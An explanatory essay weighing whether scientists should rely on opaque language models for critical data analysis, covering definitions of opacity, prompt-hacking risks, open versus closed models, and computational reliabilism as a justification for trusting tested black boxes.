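# Should Scientists Rely on Opaque Language Models for Critical Data Analysis?

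## What a language model does in data analysis, and what is hidden

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text or code in response to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Scientists now use them in data analysis to sort documents into categories, write and run statistical code, and put the results into words. Nobody, including the company that built the model, can fully trace how it gets from a prompt to its output. Philosophers of science and working researchers disagree about whether scientists should rely on such output when a published finding, a medical treatment or a policy depends on it.

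Critics argue that researchers must be able to show how they reached a result so that others can check the steps, and that a language model prevents this. Defenders answer that science has never fully met this standard. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that two trained people will label the same texts differently from the same codebook. They also cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets, which found that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average. The case for or against using an opaque model therefore depends a good deal on its job in the analysis and on which part of its working is hidden, not just on the fact that it is opaque.

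### Three roles in an analysis

In labelling, the model's output is the measurement. For example, a political scientist might have a model mark 50,000 parliamentary speeches as hostile or friendly to immigration, then use those labels as data in a statistical analysis. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected the papers in eight flagship social science journals that use language models as measuring instruments for *Validating LLMs in social science*. They found that the measurements were often central to a paper's conclusions, but that the checks on them were inconsistent and limited. Labelling errors carry through to every later step of the analysis because statistical software processes wrong labels in the same way as right ones.

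A model can also write and run the analysis as an agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it write code, run it, read the results and choose its next step. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the agents Claude Code and Codex international survey data and the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents worked from research design to written conclusion without human intervention. The numbers in such an analysis come from ordinary statistical software, and anyone with the code and data can recompute them. The model chooses which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical method to use.

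The last role is to turn estimates into a verdict. For example, a model reads six results, finds that four are negative and statistically significant, and concludes that the data support the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues separate this "verdict layer" from the "design layer" of methodological choices, with good reason. In the earlier project they used as a benchmark, 73 human research teams tested the same immigration hypothesis on identical data, and the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

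Machine-written conclusions show a similar gap. Kosmos is an AI system that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to twelve hours, then writes up its discoveries. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists could reproduce 85.5 percent of the statements based on data analysis, but found only 57.9 percent of the interpretive statements accurate. The lower figure is consistent with 11 of 19 statements, so a few different judgements would change it substantially.

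### The statistical terms

An effect estimate is the number an analysis gives for how much one thing changes with another, such as how far support for public pensions falls when the immigrant share of a country rises by ten points. It comes with a confidence interval, a range that expresses its margin of error. The method used to calculate the usual 95 percent interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. When the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

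The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero and the statistical method's assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is wrong.

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result and reporting only that one. If there is no real effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Forking paths are the many defensible choices in an analysis. Different choices can lead to different results, even when every researcher acts in good faith. The 73 teams reached estimates that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Agents can try extra paths with very little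 effort, and experimenters have begun to measure whether agents' choices merely vary or lean toward a desired result.

### What opacity means

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. An element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether X has grounds to believe the result. The relevant elements can differ between people, since a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs spelled out may be trivial to another. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for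 any person or group to reproduce.

On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity can shrink as a user learns more, and that two users can face different amounts of it at the same time. Essential opacity is the part that no amount of study can remove for a being with limited memory and lifespan.

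Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, identify two reasons why a person may not "know" the steps in the definition's sense. She may lack *access* to them, for example because the machine discards them as it goes, or she may have access but be unable to *survey* them, that is, to check them all in the time she has. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, also emphasizes time, arguing that what matters is whether the person responsible for a decision can follow the steps soon enough to use them.

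Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that these definitions are too narrow, because the large number of computations is only part of what makes a simulation opaque. Language models lend some support to his objection. The people who build a climate simulation write down the equations that each step approximates, but nobody wrote down the rule a language model uses to sort speeches. Training produced billions of numbers, called weights, and a single weight has no meaning that a political scientist could compare with a codebook. Someone with unlimited time could check every multiplication and might still not know why the model marked a speech as hostile.

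### Four things that can stay hidden

People who call a language model a black box may have any of several complaints in mind, and they call for different remedies.

One complaint is about the inner computation, the arithmetic between the prompt and the answer. Some developers publish the weights of their models, but this does not resolve the complaint. Anyone who downloads such an "open-weight" model can print every intermediate value, but in Durán and Formanek's terms, this gives them access to the computation without the ability to survey it.

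Commercial secrecy is a separate source of opacity, since a company may decline to reveal how it designed a model or what texts it trained the model on. A researcher who doesn't know the training data may unknowingly test the model on texts it has already seen, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most opaque about training data and computing resources. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Disclosure would completely remove this kind of opacity, and a researcher who wants to know the training data can sometimes choose a model whose makers have published it.

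The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it normally draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. The company behind a closed model can update or withdraw it. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), companies may do this without telling users, and a careful record of the version and prompt does not always let a researcher recover the old model. Open-weight models help a great deal here, because a laboratory can save one, run it on its own computers and set it to always choose the most probable next word. In principle, the same prompt then produces exactly the same output.

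How much this helps depends on the case. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that repeated scores from Google's closed Gemini Flash model had an average standard deviation below 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 9, which is small enough for many studies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a perfectly stable measure can still be systematically biased, in which case it gives the same wrong answer every time. Their warning applies to both open and closed models.

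The last kind of hiddenness arises even when the record is complete. Kosmos links every statement in its reports to a piece of code or a publication, and Mitchener and colleagues describe its reasoning as traceable. A single run executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and processes 1,500 papers. Reading the code alone, at ten seconds a line, would take about 117 hours. A reader can trace any one claim, but will have a hard time finding out why the system used one control variable rather than another, or what happened to the analyses left out of the report. Disclosing more would not make these answers easier to find, because it would only lengthen the record.

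Published code solves part of this problem, for human analysts as well as machines. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their two agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and social policy. With only the written description of the methods, the agents exactly matched about one percent of the values or fewer, but with the original code they matched all of them. Four decisions about how to prepare the data appeared only in the code, not in the article or its supplement. Readers can see from such code which choices somebody made, but often not the reasons for them.

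In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of the way that code runs on particular hardware and data. She advises scientists to seek whichever form their task needs. A researcher who worries about reproducibility needs a saved model and fixed settings, but these will not show whether the model responds to a speaker's party and ignores what the speaker says.

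### Critical analyses, reliance and trust

An analysis is critical when a published claim, a treatment, a policy or later research will depend on it and its errors may go unnoticed. If a chemist asks a model to rank the compounds her laboratory should make next, a bad ranking may waste a month, but the experiments will expose it. By contrast, no later experiment will correct the error when a health ministry bases a payment rule on a wrong coefficient estimated from 100,000 machine-labelled patient records. The mistake is likely to be a silent error, one that raises no warning and leaves a plausible-looking result.

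The literature on this question uses the word "trust" loosely. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as a climber does with a rope. Trust, in the stronger sense many philosophers use, also involves holding someone answerable. A patient who trusts a surgeon can demand an explanation when the operation goes wrong, and can feel betrayed. Durán and Formanek write about trust in the results of simulations, but they mostly defend reliance on a process that has proved reliable. A language model cannot answer for an analysis as a co-author can, so if scientists rely on one, someone else has to take responsibility for the analysis and needs some grounds for doing so.

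### How common the practice is

Many scientists already use AI in their work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and on average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. However, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, data collection and checking results, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

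Mihai Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that of those who save time by using AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. He added that the burden of checking varies by field, since formal rules can settle whether a proof is correct, while a predicted protein function has to be tested in a laboratory.

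These figures are probably too high, because the study recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. They also cover specialised scientific models and uses such as writing, so they do not show how many analyses rely on a language model. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, comes closer. It found that 81 percent had used AI in their research by February and March 2026, and that writing code to analyse data was the most common use. Only 20 percent used coding agents every week, ranging from 39 percent of economists to 4 percent of education researchers. This sample also leans toward people curious about AI, because Anthropic offered participants access to its own product.

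How closely scientists check the output is harder to establish. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Some will have checked the rest by other means. But in a 2025 survey that Aiken (2026) cites, only 27 percent of researchers thought they had adequate training in AI tools, though 58 percent used them in their work, up from 37 percent a year earlier.

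*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers and found that only 8 argue against automated labelling with language models, while a large fraction recommend it without rigorous checks. In the wider debate, researchers hold four main positions. Some would keep language models out of critical analyses altogether, because nobody can explain why a model produced a given output. Others would rely on a model as they rely on any black box that has passed its tests, a view with a philosophical basis in Durán and Formanek's "computational reliabilism". A more cautious group would trust only the code that a model writes, since people can read it and run it again. A fourth group treats the model as an imperfect measuring instrument and uses a sample of labels from careful human coders to correct the resulting estimates.

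## The case for keeping language models out of critical analysis

Most researchers who want to keep language models out of critical analysis accept them for other work, such as correcting grammar. They object to treating a model's output as evidence. Some of their reasons apply to every language model, and others only to closed commercial models, which a company runs on its own servers without releasing the weights.

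### Prompt-hacking

*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) makes one of the broadest cases, comparing a researcher who adjusts prompts to one who p-hacks. A model's output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, so two people who ask for the same thing in slightly different words can get different data. The output also reflects biases in the model's training texts. Possible prompts are unlimited, so nobody can try them all and report the full range of results. A researcher who dislikes one result can therefore keep rewording the prompt until a better one appears, perhaps without noticing.

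Kosch and Feger call the systematic form of this PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The name echoes HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose a political scientist expects that speeches about immigration became more hostile after an election, but the labels from her first prompt show no change. She revises the prompt to count sarcasm as hostility, then to count talk of crime as well. After a third revision, the difference becomes significant. Each change looks like a sensible clarification, but she includes only the fourth prompt in her article.

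If a researcher labels the same speeches with 20 different prompts and there is no real change to find, her chance of at least one significant result is between 5 percent, the chance for a single test, and 64 percent, the chance for 20 independent tests. It is below 64 percent because the prompts will often agree. But another prompt takes almost no time or money, so she has little reason to stop at 20.

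Kosch and Feger's advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". A p-hacker misuses a neutral technique, and other researchers can expose the misuse by repeating the analysis. But a language model, they argue, is biased to begin with and its output varies from run to run, so even correct use cannot guarantee a valid result. They allow exceptions when the benefits outweigh the risks, the task suits the model and no established method would achieve the same goal. In those cases, they say, researchers should register their prompts in advance, record every later change, and repeat the prompts over time to see whether the answers stay the same.

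Their opinion paper reports no experiment, and several of its points apply equally to people. The wording of a codebook affects how human coders label data, coders have biases too, and the number of possible codebooks is also unlimited. The 73 teams in the immigration study reached very different results without using any prompts. Statistical methods do not guarantee validity either, since a regression with the wrong control variables gives a misleading answer however carefully someone runs it. Requiring such a guarantee would rule out most empirical research.

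However, retraining human coders and relabeling 50,000 speeches can take months, while a new prompt may take an afternoon, so PARKing is much easier than its human equivalent. Language models also differ from significance tests. A statistician can work out in advance how often a test will give a false positive if its assumptions hold, but nobody can do the same for a language model's labels. The researcher has to measure the error rate for each task, as she would with human coders, and the social scientists whose papers Desai and colleagues collected did so inconsistently.

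Researchers sometimes have good reason to change a prompt. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, list four reasons why a model may fail at a task. The task may be beyond any language model or only beyond the one in use, the developer's safety training may interfere, or the prompt may be poor. For poor prompts they recommend more rewording and testing, the practice that worries Kosch and Feger. A researcher improves her measurement if she rewords the prompt until the model's labels match expert labels on a sample, but she corrupts it if she rewords the prompt until her hypothesis is confirmed. She can prevent this by settling on a final prompt before she estimates any effect, and a dated registration lets readers check that she did.

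### Specialised and interpretable tools

In one of four opposing contributions to *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that language models are usually the wrong tool. In their view, a language model represents patterns of words in text, not the information a person gets from reading it, so they reject proposals to replace human annotators with language models. For most scientific work that people and machines share, they prefer small models built for and tested on a single task, which they expect to perform better and be easier to understand and fix.

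In the 2023 preprint of *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues called language models unlikely to provide an effective basis for most of this work. In the published version, they say only that they expect other tools to be more effective, a more modest claim that is easier to test. In both versions, they accept that language models may be adequate for generating code, so their objection applies mainly to labelling and interpretation. They want no new bans because they think existing norms already rule out the bad uses. For example, they regard using a model in place of human subjects as fabricating data.

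Eric Schulz and his co-authors reply in the same article that a general tool saves scientists the time of building and learning a specialised one for each task. They compare a language model to a knowledgeable research assistant who sometimes makes mistakes. Bender's group answer that people can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, while a tool's errors are the responsibility of its user. Marco Marelli and his co-authors accept language models in science but also reject the comparison. They point out that a supervisor can ask an assistant for her reasons, whereas nobody understands why a model makes the errors it does or when it will make them. An assistant's account of her reasoning may also be wrong, but a supervisor who learns that the assistant misread a category can guess which other records to check.

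These arguments about responsibility do not depend on how capable a model is, but some of the evidence in this debate does. Binz and colleagues mention that the best models could not multiply two four-digit numbers unless they wrote code. They also recall Galactica, a model for scientists that Meta withdrew after three days in 2022 because it made up papers. Argyle and colleagues mention models that could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Newer models no longer fail in these ways, so these examples are now a poor reason to reject language models.

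Bender's group also noted that no published study had measured how much effort researchers need to check a model's output, or how accurately they check it under pressure. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues now gives a rough idea of the effort, but it did not measure accuracy.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives a more precise argument for simple tools in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An interpretable model uses a rule that a person can follow. Many developers instead build a black box and add a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin points out that the explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user who cannot tell which cases those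 are has little reason to trust it.

Rudin also argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can follow. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system with a secret formula. She makes this claim mainly about structured data, that is, tables in which each variable has a clear meaning.

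Rudin's argument is therefore strong for some critical analyses and weaker for others. A researcher who wants to predict hospital readmissions from age, diagnosis and blood tests should try an interpretable model first. A readable rule for identifying hostile speeches is harder to write, because a speaker may quote an insult to condemn it. A researcher studying such speeches may have to choose between a classifier she can follow and a more accurate one she cannot. Rudin's warning about explanations still applies, because a language model asked why it marked a speech as hostile generates more text, which may not reflect the computation that produced the label.

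### The refusal in qualitative research

In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher reads interviews closely, develops themes from them and examines how her own background shapes her reading. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter signed by 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) hold that only a human can do this. Glessmer (2026) summarises the letter's three grounds with approval: generative AI cannot make meaning, humans should do qualitative research, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. The signers acknowledge that the third ground is more ethical than methodological but consider the three connected.

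Better models would not refute the first two grounds, because if the method consists of a person reflecting on her own interpretation, a program that finds the same themes has not carried it out. For the same reason, the argument does not extend to sorting 50,000 speeches with a fixed codebook, where the researcher wants any competent coder to choose the same labels and her own perspective should make no difference. The letter also makes a broader claim, though. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes its statement that all qualitative research should remain "a distinctly human practice".

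De Paoli thinks it is more useful to ask whether a researcher working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human one. He discusses a test in which Jowsey and co-authors asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to thematically analyze five open datasets. One came from a study of 12 parents and 21 practitioners, in which the original researchers had found ten themes. In September 2024, Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents. It made up seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

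De Paoli blames the design of the test. The testers entered the whole dataset at once, asked for all six phases of the analysis in one prompt, and did little to improve the prompt afterwards. Argyle and colleagues' reasoning supports him, since they hold that one success can show that a model is capable of a task, but one failure cannot show that language models in general are incapable of it. Copilot has also changed since 2024. Made-up quotations are still a danger, but a simple program can check each quotation against the transcripts. A plausible theme that the interviews do not support is harder to catch.

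Other qualitative researchers share the letter's worries but not its conclusion. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, accepts the concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but denies that they justify rejecting all use of AI. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting AI completely could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* is more hostile. Its author reports working with thousands of researchers who already use AI in reflexive analysis, but the popularity of a practice does not show that it is sound. The author also founded an AI platform for such research and so has a commercial interest in the outcome.

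*Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* objects to treating "generative AI" as a single method, because many models are open and researchers can run and configure them on their own computers. Several common complaints about language models apply only to closed ones.

### The narrower refusal of closed models

Two short commentaries in early 2024 set out the case against closed models. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) discussed the models' merits and limits for social science in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) argued that researchers should explicitly justify using them, in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Arnault Chatelain, one of Ollion's co-authors, later explained in Polytechnique Insights' *Is generative AI a winning tool for research?* that closed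 models can become unavailable overnight, and warned against sending health records and other sensitive data to private companies. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Spirling objects to the secret training data and wants researchers to develop open models together. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) ask psychologists to prioritize open models in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*.

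Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examine in detail which conclusions a closed model cannot support. They begin with the problem that models change between versions. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers changed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. Schulz's group could no longer reproduce the first results of one of their own papers while revising it, probably because the company had changed the model.

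Michaelov and colleagues also point out that a commercial chatbot contains more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and a researcher cannot tell which part is responsible for an answer. She also usually sees only the text, not the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. If she uses the model for medical diagnosis, she will want to know how likely each alternative is. She can ask the model for a percentage, but it may not match those probabilities.

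Michaelov and colleagues discuss research on language models themselves, but the problem of changing versions also applies to labelling. Suppose a researcher compares a closed model's labels with expert labels for 500 speeches and then has the model label the other 49,500. Her comparison is evidence about the rest only if the same version labelled both sets. If the company updates the model in between, the version she checked is not the one that labelled the remaining speeches, and nothing alerts her to the error.

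The problem is much smaller when the model writes code. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for one-off solutions that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs. An analysis script likewise keeps working after the company withdraws the model.

Nobody can exactly repeat human labelling either, because student coders graduate and those who stay may apply the codebook a little differently a year later. With both people and models, a researcher can publish the labels so that others can redo the statistics. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* adds that economists already rely on a good deal of proprietary software, and that the challenges of commercial language models are not new. But a research team knows when it replaces its coders, while a company can replace a model without telling anyone. A model may also have seen the expert labels in training,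 whereas human coders are unlikely to have memorised them.

Ecologists depend on many other closed tools. *The black-box future of ecology and conservation*, by Ivan Jarić and co-authors (*BioScience*, August 2026), describes them. According to ThePrint's *AI is helping biodiversity research. Scientists can’t see behind the algorithms* (2026), the paper defines a black box as a system that its users cannot independently inspect, evaluate, reproduce or even understand. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* lists the paper's examples, which include language models, satellite products with secret processing steps, tracking devices that provide an animal's processed locations but withhold the raw data, and companies that recruit survey participants without fully explaining how.

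The objection that outsiders cannot inspect closed language models also applies to these tools, and few ecologists could work without any of them. Jarić and his co-authors recommend open tools where possible, but do not propose banning closed ones. They advise researchers who use closed tools to test them on transparent datasets, compare results across several methods, and record versions and settings. Co-author Karen Anderson adds that secrecy is only part of the problem, because some tools are so complex that even their developers may struggle to understand them.

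### What an open model restores

A researcher can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, run it without a company's hidden instructions and filters, and see the probability of every possible label. For example, she can send human coders all the speeches for which "hostile" and "friendly" were almost equally likely.

Exact reruns take care because the hardware, the software version and the numerical precision of the weights can all change a model's output, as Michaelov and colleagues note. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) likewise found that open models allow complete replication only if researchers fix the versions and control the computing environment. It suggests that studies using a closed model should include at least one open model for comparison.

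An open model also weakens part of Kosch and Feger's argument. They hold that repeating an analysis can expose p-hacking but not prompt-hacking, because a language model's output varies. With a saved model and fixed settings, a sceptical reader can run 100 other reasonable prompts on the same speeches and see how often the published result holds. The researcher can still engage in PARKing, but others are more likely to catch her.

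*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that open models often lag behind the best closed models and need expensive hardware, though Michaelov and colleagues point out that some companies now host open models cheaply. Michaelov and colleagues also argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot make reliable comparisons. This seems too strict for a researcher with her own expert labels. She can test both kinds of model on the same speeches in the same week and save all the labels. Her comparison may not hold for next year's version, but it can show which set of labels is better for her study.

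The training data often remain secret as well. According to the software engineering guidelines, Meta and Google release the weights of Llama and Gemma but not the training data. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are among the few models whose makers release both, so a researcher can check whether the data contain her test texts. Even then, she will not know why the model chose a particular label, a limit Chatelain finds in open and closed models alike. Michaelov and colleagues add that openness does not show that a model's labels measure what the researcher wants to measure.

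### What would change a refuser's mind

Judging by their own conditions, Kosch and Feger could be persuaded by studies that register a wide range of prompts and several models in advance, run them all repeatedly, and report how often the conclusion changes. If it rarely changed across many such studies, and the models' labels also agreed with experts' labels, there would be much less reason to worry about the wording of prompts. Agreement among the models alone would not be enough, because they may share biases. Neither language models nor any other method of analysis could meet a literal demand for guaranteed validity.

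The most relevant evidence for Bender's group would be a direct comparison of a language model and a small specialised model on new texts, including the cost of building each. They would also want a study, so far missing, in which experimenters plant errors in a model's output and count how many of those errors busy researchers find. Rudin's argument would no longer apply to a particular task if a serious attempt at an interpretable model performed so poorly that using it changed the study's estimate.

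Companies could address many of the objections to closed models. Michaelov and colleagues want them to let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give trustworthy assurances that they are doing so. As of March 2026, they knew of no company that offered all this. Researchers would also need some way to check whether their test texts were in the training data.

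Test results would do little to change the minds of the researchers who signed the qualitative researchers' letter. Cleaner energy and better conditions for the workers who filter toxic content would weaken their ethical objection. To overcome their other two objections, someone would have to convince them that a researcher can let a model do some of the work and still make the interpretation her own. Greenhalgh tries to make that case by distinguishing AI-led analysis from human-led analysis.

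## The case that a tested black box needs no explanation

Scientists often rely on processes that they cannot follow step by step. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations, is meant to justify this. The theory holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a computation that yields true results most of the time, even if no one can follow its steps. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. If he is right, a researcher can accept everything critics say about the hidden workings of a language model and still use its output, provided she has good evidence that the model is reliable.

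### Reliability without insight

The theory adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. Goldman compared a way of forming beliefs to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck. Likewise, a researcher learns very little from one correct label by a language model. But if the model has correctly labelled 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen speeches, she has reason to expect it to label the next speech from the same collection correctly.

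Goldman did not require people to know that the process behind a belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek think that scientists should have to give reasons, and that the methods behind those reasons must also be reliable. For example, nobody should trust a simulation that depends on a faulty random-number generator. For a language model, the researcher's evidence might be the model's agreement with expert labels, which depends on how well the experts applied the codebook. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

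Reliabilism also doesn't settle which process has to be reliable. When a model labels a speech, one could describe the process as a language model answering a question, as a particular model sorting political texts, or as one version of that model applying one prompt to British speeches since 2015. The success rate may be different for each description. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman examined it at length in a 1998 paper. It matters little for an espresso machine, which does only one thing, but a great deal for a model that people use for thousands of tasks. The safest course is to test the process as most narrowly described, because a model that sorts texts well in general may still do poorly on the speeches in question.

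### Four kinds of evidence

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which may reflect an individual's quirks, but they offer no way to measure how strong each source is.

Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the intended equations. Engineers can verify that the software behind a language model does its arithmetic correctly. But nobody wrote an equation for hostile speech, so they have nothing further to compare the computation with. Verification is more useful when a model writes code, because a programmer can compare the code with the written plan for the analysis.

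Validation, which compares results with the world, also works for language models. Suppose a researcher finds that a model agrees with expert labels on 450 of 500 speeches, or 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 87 to 93 percent. Engineers would then ask whether this accuracy will hold under the conditions of intended use and whether it is high enough. The researcher can answer the first question if she drew the 500 speeches at random from the collection she is studying. The answer to the second depends on her hypothesis. An error rate of 10 percent may be harmless if she expects a difference of 30 points between two parties, but far too high if she expects a difference of 3.

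In robustness analysis, researchers build several models of the same thing and see which results they share. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the country into populations connected by travel. Infections peaked at nearly the same time in both, but the share of people infected was 5 to 10 percent higher in the second. The researchers could explain the difference, because the second simulation assumed that people within each population mix evenly.

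Following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, Durán and Formanek want the models in such a comparison to differ in structure, not just in settings. By this standard, rewording a prompt is a weak test because the model stays the same. Comparing models from different companies is better, but those models probably learned from many of the same texts and may share mistakes. If they disagree, nobody can trace the disagreement to an assumption the way the epidemic researchers did with theirs.

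A method's record of successes and failures is most informative if the method stays the same. Durán and Formanek point out that researchers keep changing a simulation while they develop it but eventually settle on a stable version. They also warn that a method with a good record in one field may fail in another. Language models have long records, but largely on other tasks and in versions that their makers have since replaced. A laboratory could build a more useful record by using the same open-weight model for one kind of label and publishing its error rate in every study.

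Experts support a simulation by approving its assumptions and judging whether its results are plausible. No expert chose the assumptions in a language model's weights, so experts can only judge its results. A political scientist would notice if a model marked 95 percent of speeches as hostile, but she would probably miss a silent error that left the results plausible. Durán and Formanek accept that climate science has to rely more on expert knowledge because data for validation are scarce. Such data are also scarce when an agent analyses a new dataset and nobody knows the right answer, but experts understand a language model much less well than a climate model.

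### Medicines, experts and collaborators

The bioethicist Alex John London compares opaque AI with medicines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium for decades to treat bipolar disorder, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had evidence that the drug worked. London adds that doctors have often adopted treatments because a plausible theory favoured them, and later found that the treatments did not help. He therefore gives demonstrated accuracy priority over explanation.

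This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that scientists must never rely on what they cannot explain. But medicine also has a demanding standard for testing. A clinical trial tests a fixed compound at a set dose for a named condition, and doctors continue to report side effects after the drug is on sale. Evidence that aspirin relieves headaches does not show that it cures infections. London wants regulators to restrict AI systems in a similar way, to the tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate. By this standard, a researcher who has validated a model's labels for hostility has not yet shown that it can identify sarcasm.

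In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) compares people who use opaque AI with laypeople who defer to experts. A patient would need years of training to follow her doctor's reasoning, but she is usually sensible to accept the diagnosis. Ross adapts the philosopher John Hardwig's account of such deference to AI in decisions that can seriously affect people's welfare. She would allow an opaque model only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the required scale, no transparent model could in practice do it, and nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available.

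These conditions rule out many existing uses, as Ross acknowledges, including any task that one of Rudin's interpretable models could do just as well. A researcher with several million speeches to label could meet the conditions more easily.

Ross argues that laypeople's trust in experts depends mainly on institutions, and less on the experts' goodness. Professional bodies license doctors and can withdraw the licence, and other experts can challenge a diagnosis. AI has a short and uneven record, and the organisations that might certify it are new. Ross tentatively suggests measuring AI's history in training epochs instead of years. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, so a thousand epochs provide no new evidence about how a model performs in use. Her better suggestion is for developers to build several models with different designs and training data, and check whether the models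 reach the same decision.

Schulz and his co-authors' comparison of a language model to a research assistant also gives some support to relying on opaque models, because scientists cannot inspect a human assistant's mind either. But they can hold a human assistant answerable for her work, and philosophers disagree about whether science needs that accountability.

### Who can answer for an opaque model

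In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists need to be able to trust one another in the strong sense, which involves holding someone answerable. In a large research project, nobody has the time or knowledge to check everything the others do. For example, a biologist has to trust that the project's statistician is honest and careful. Koskinen calls this the "necessary trust view" and thinks most philosophers who study scientific collaboration accept it.

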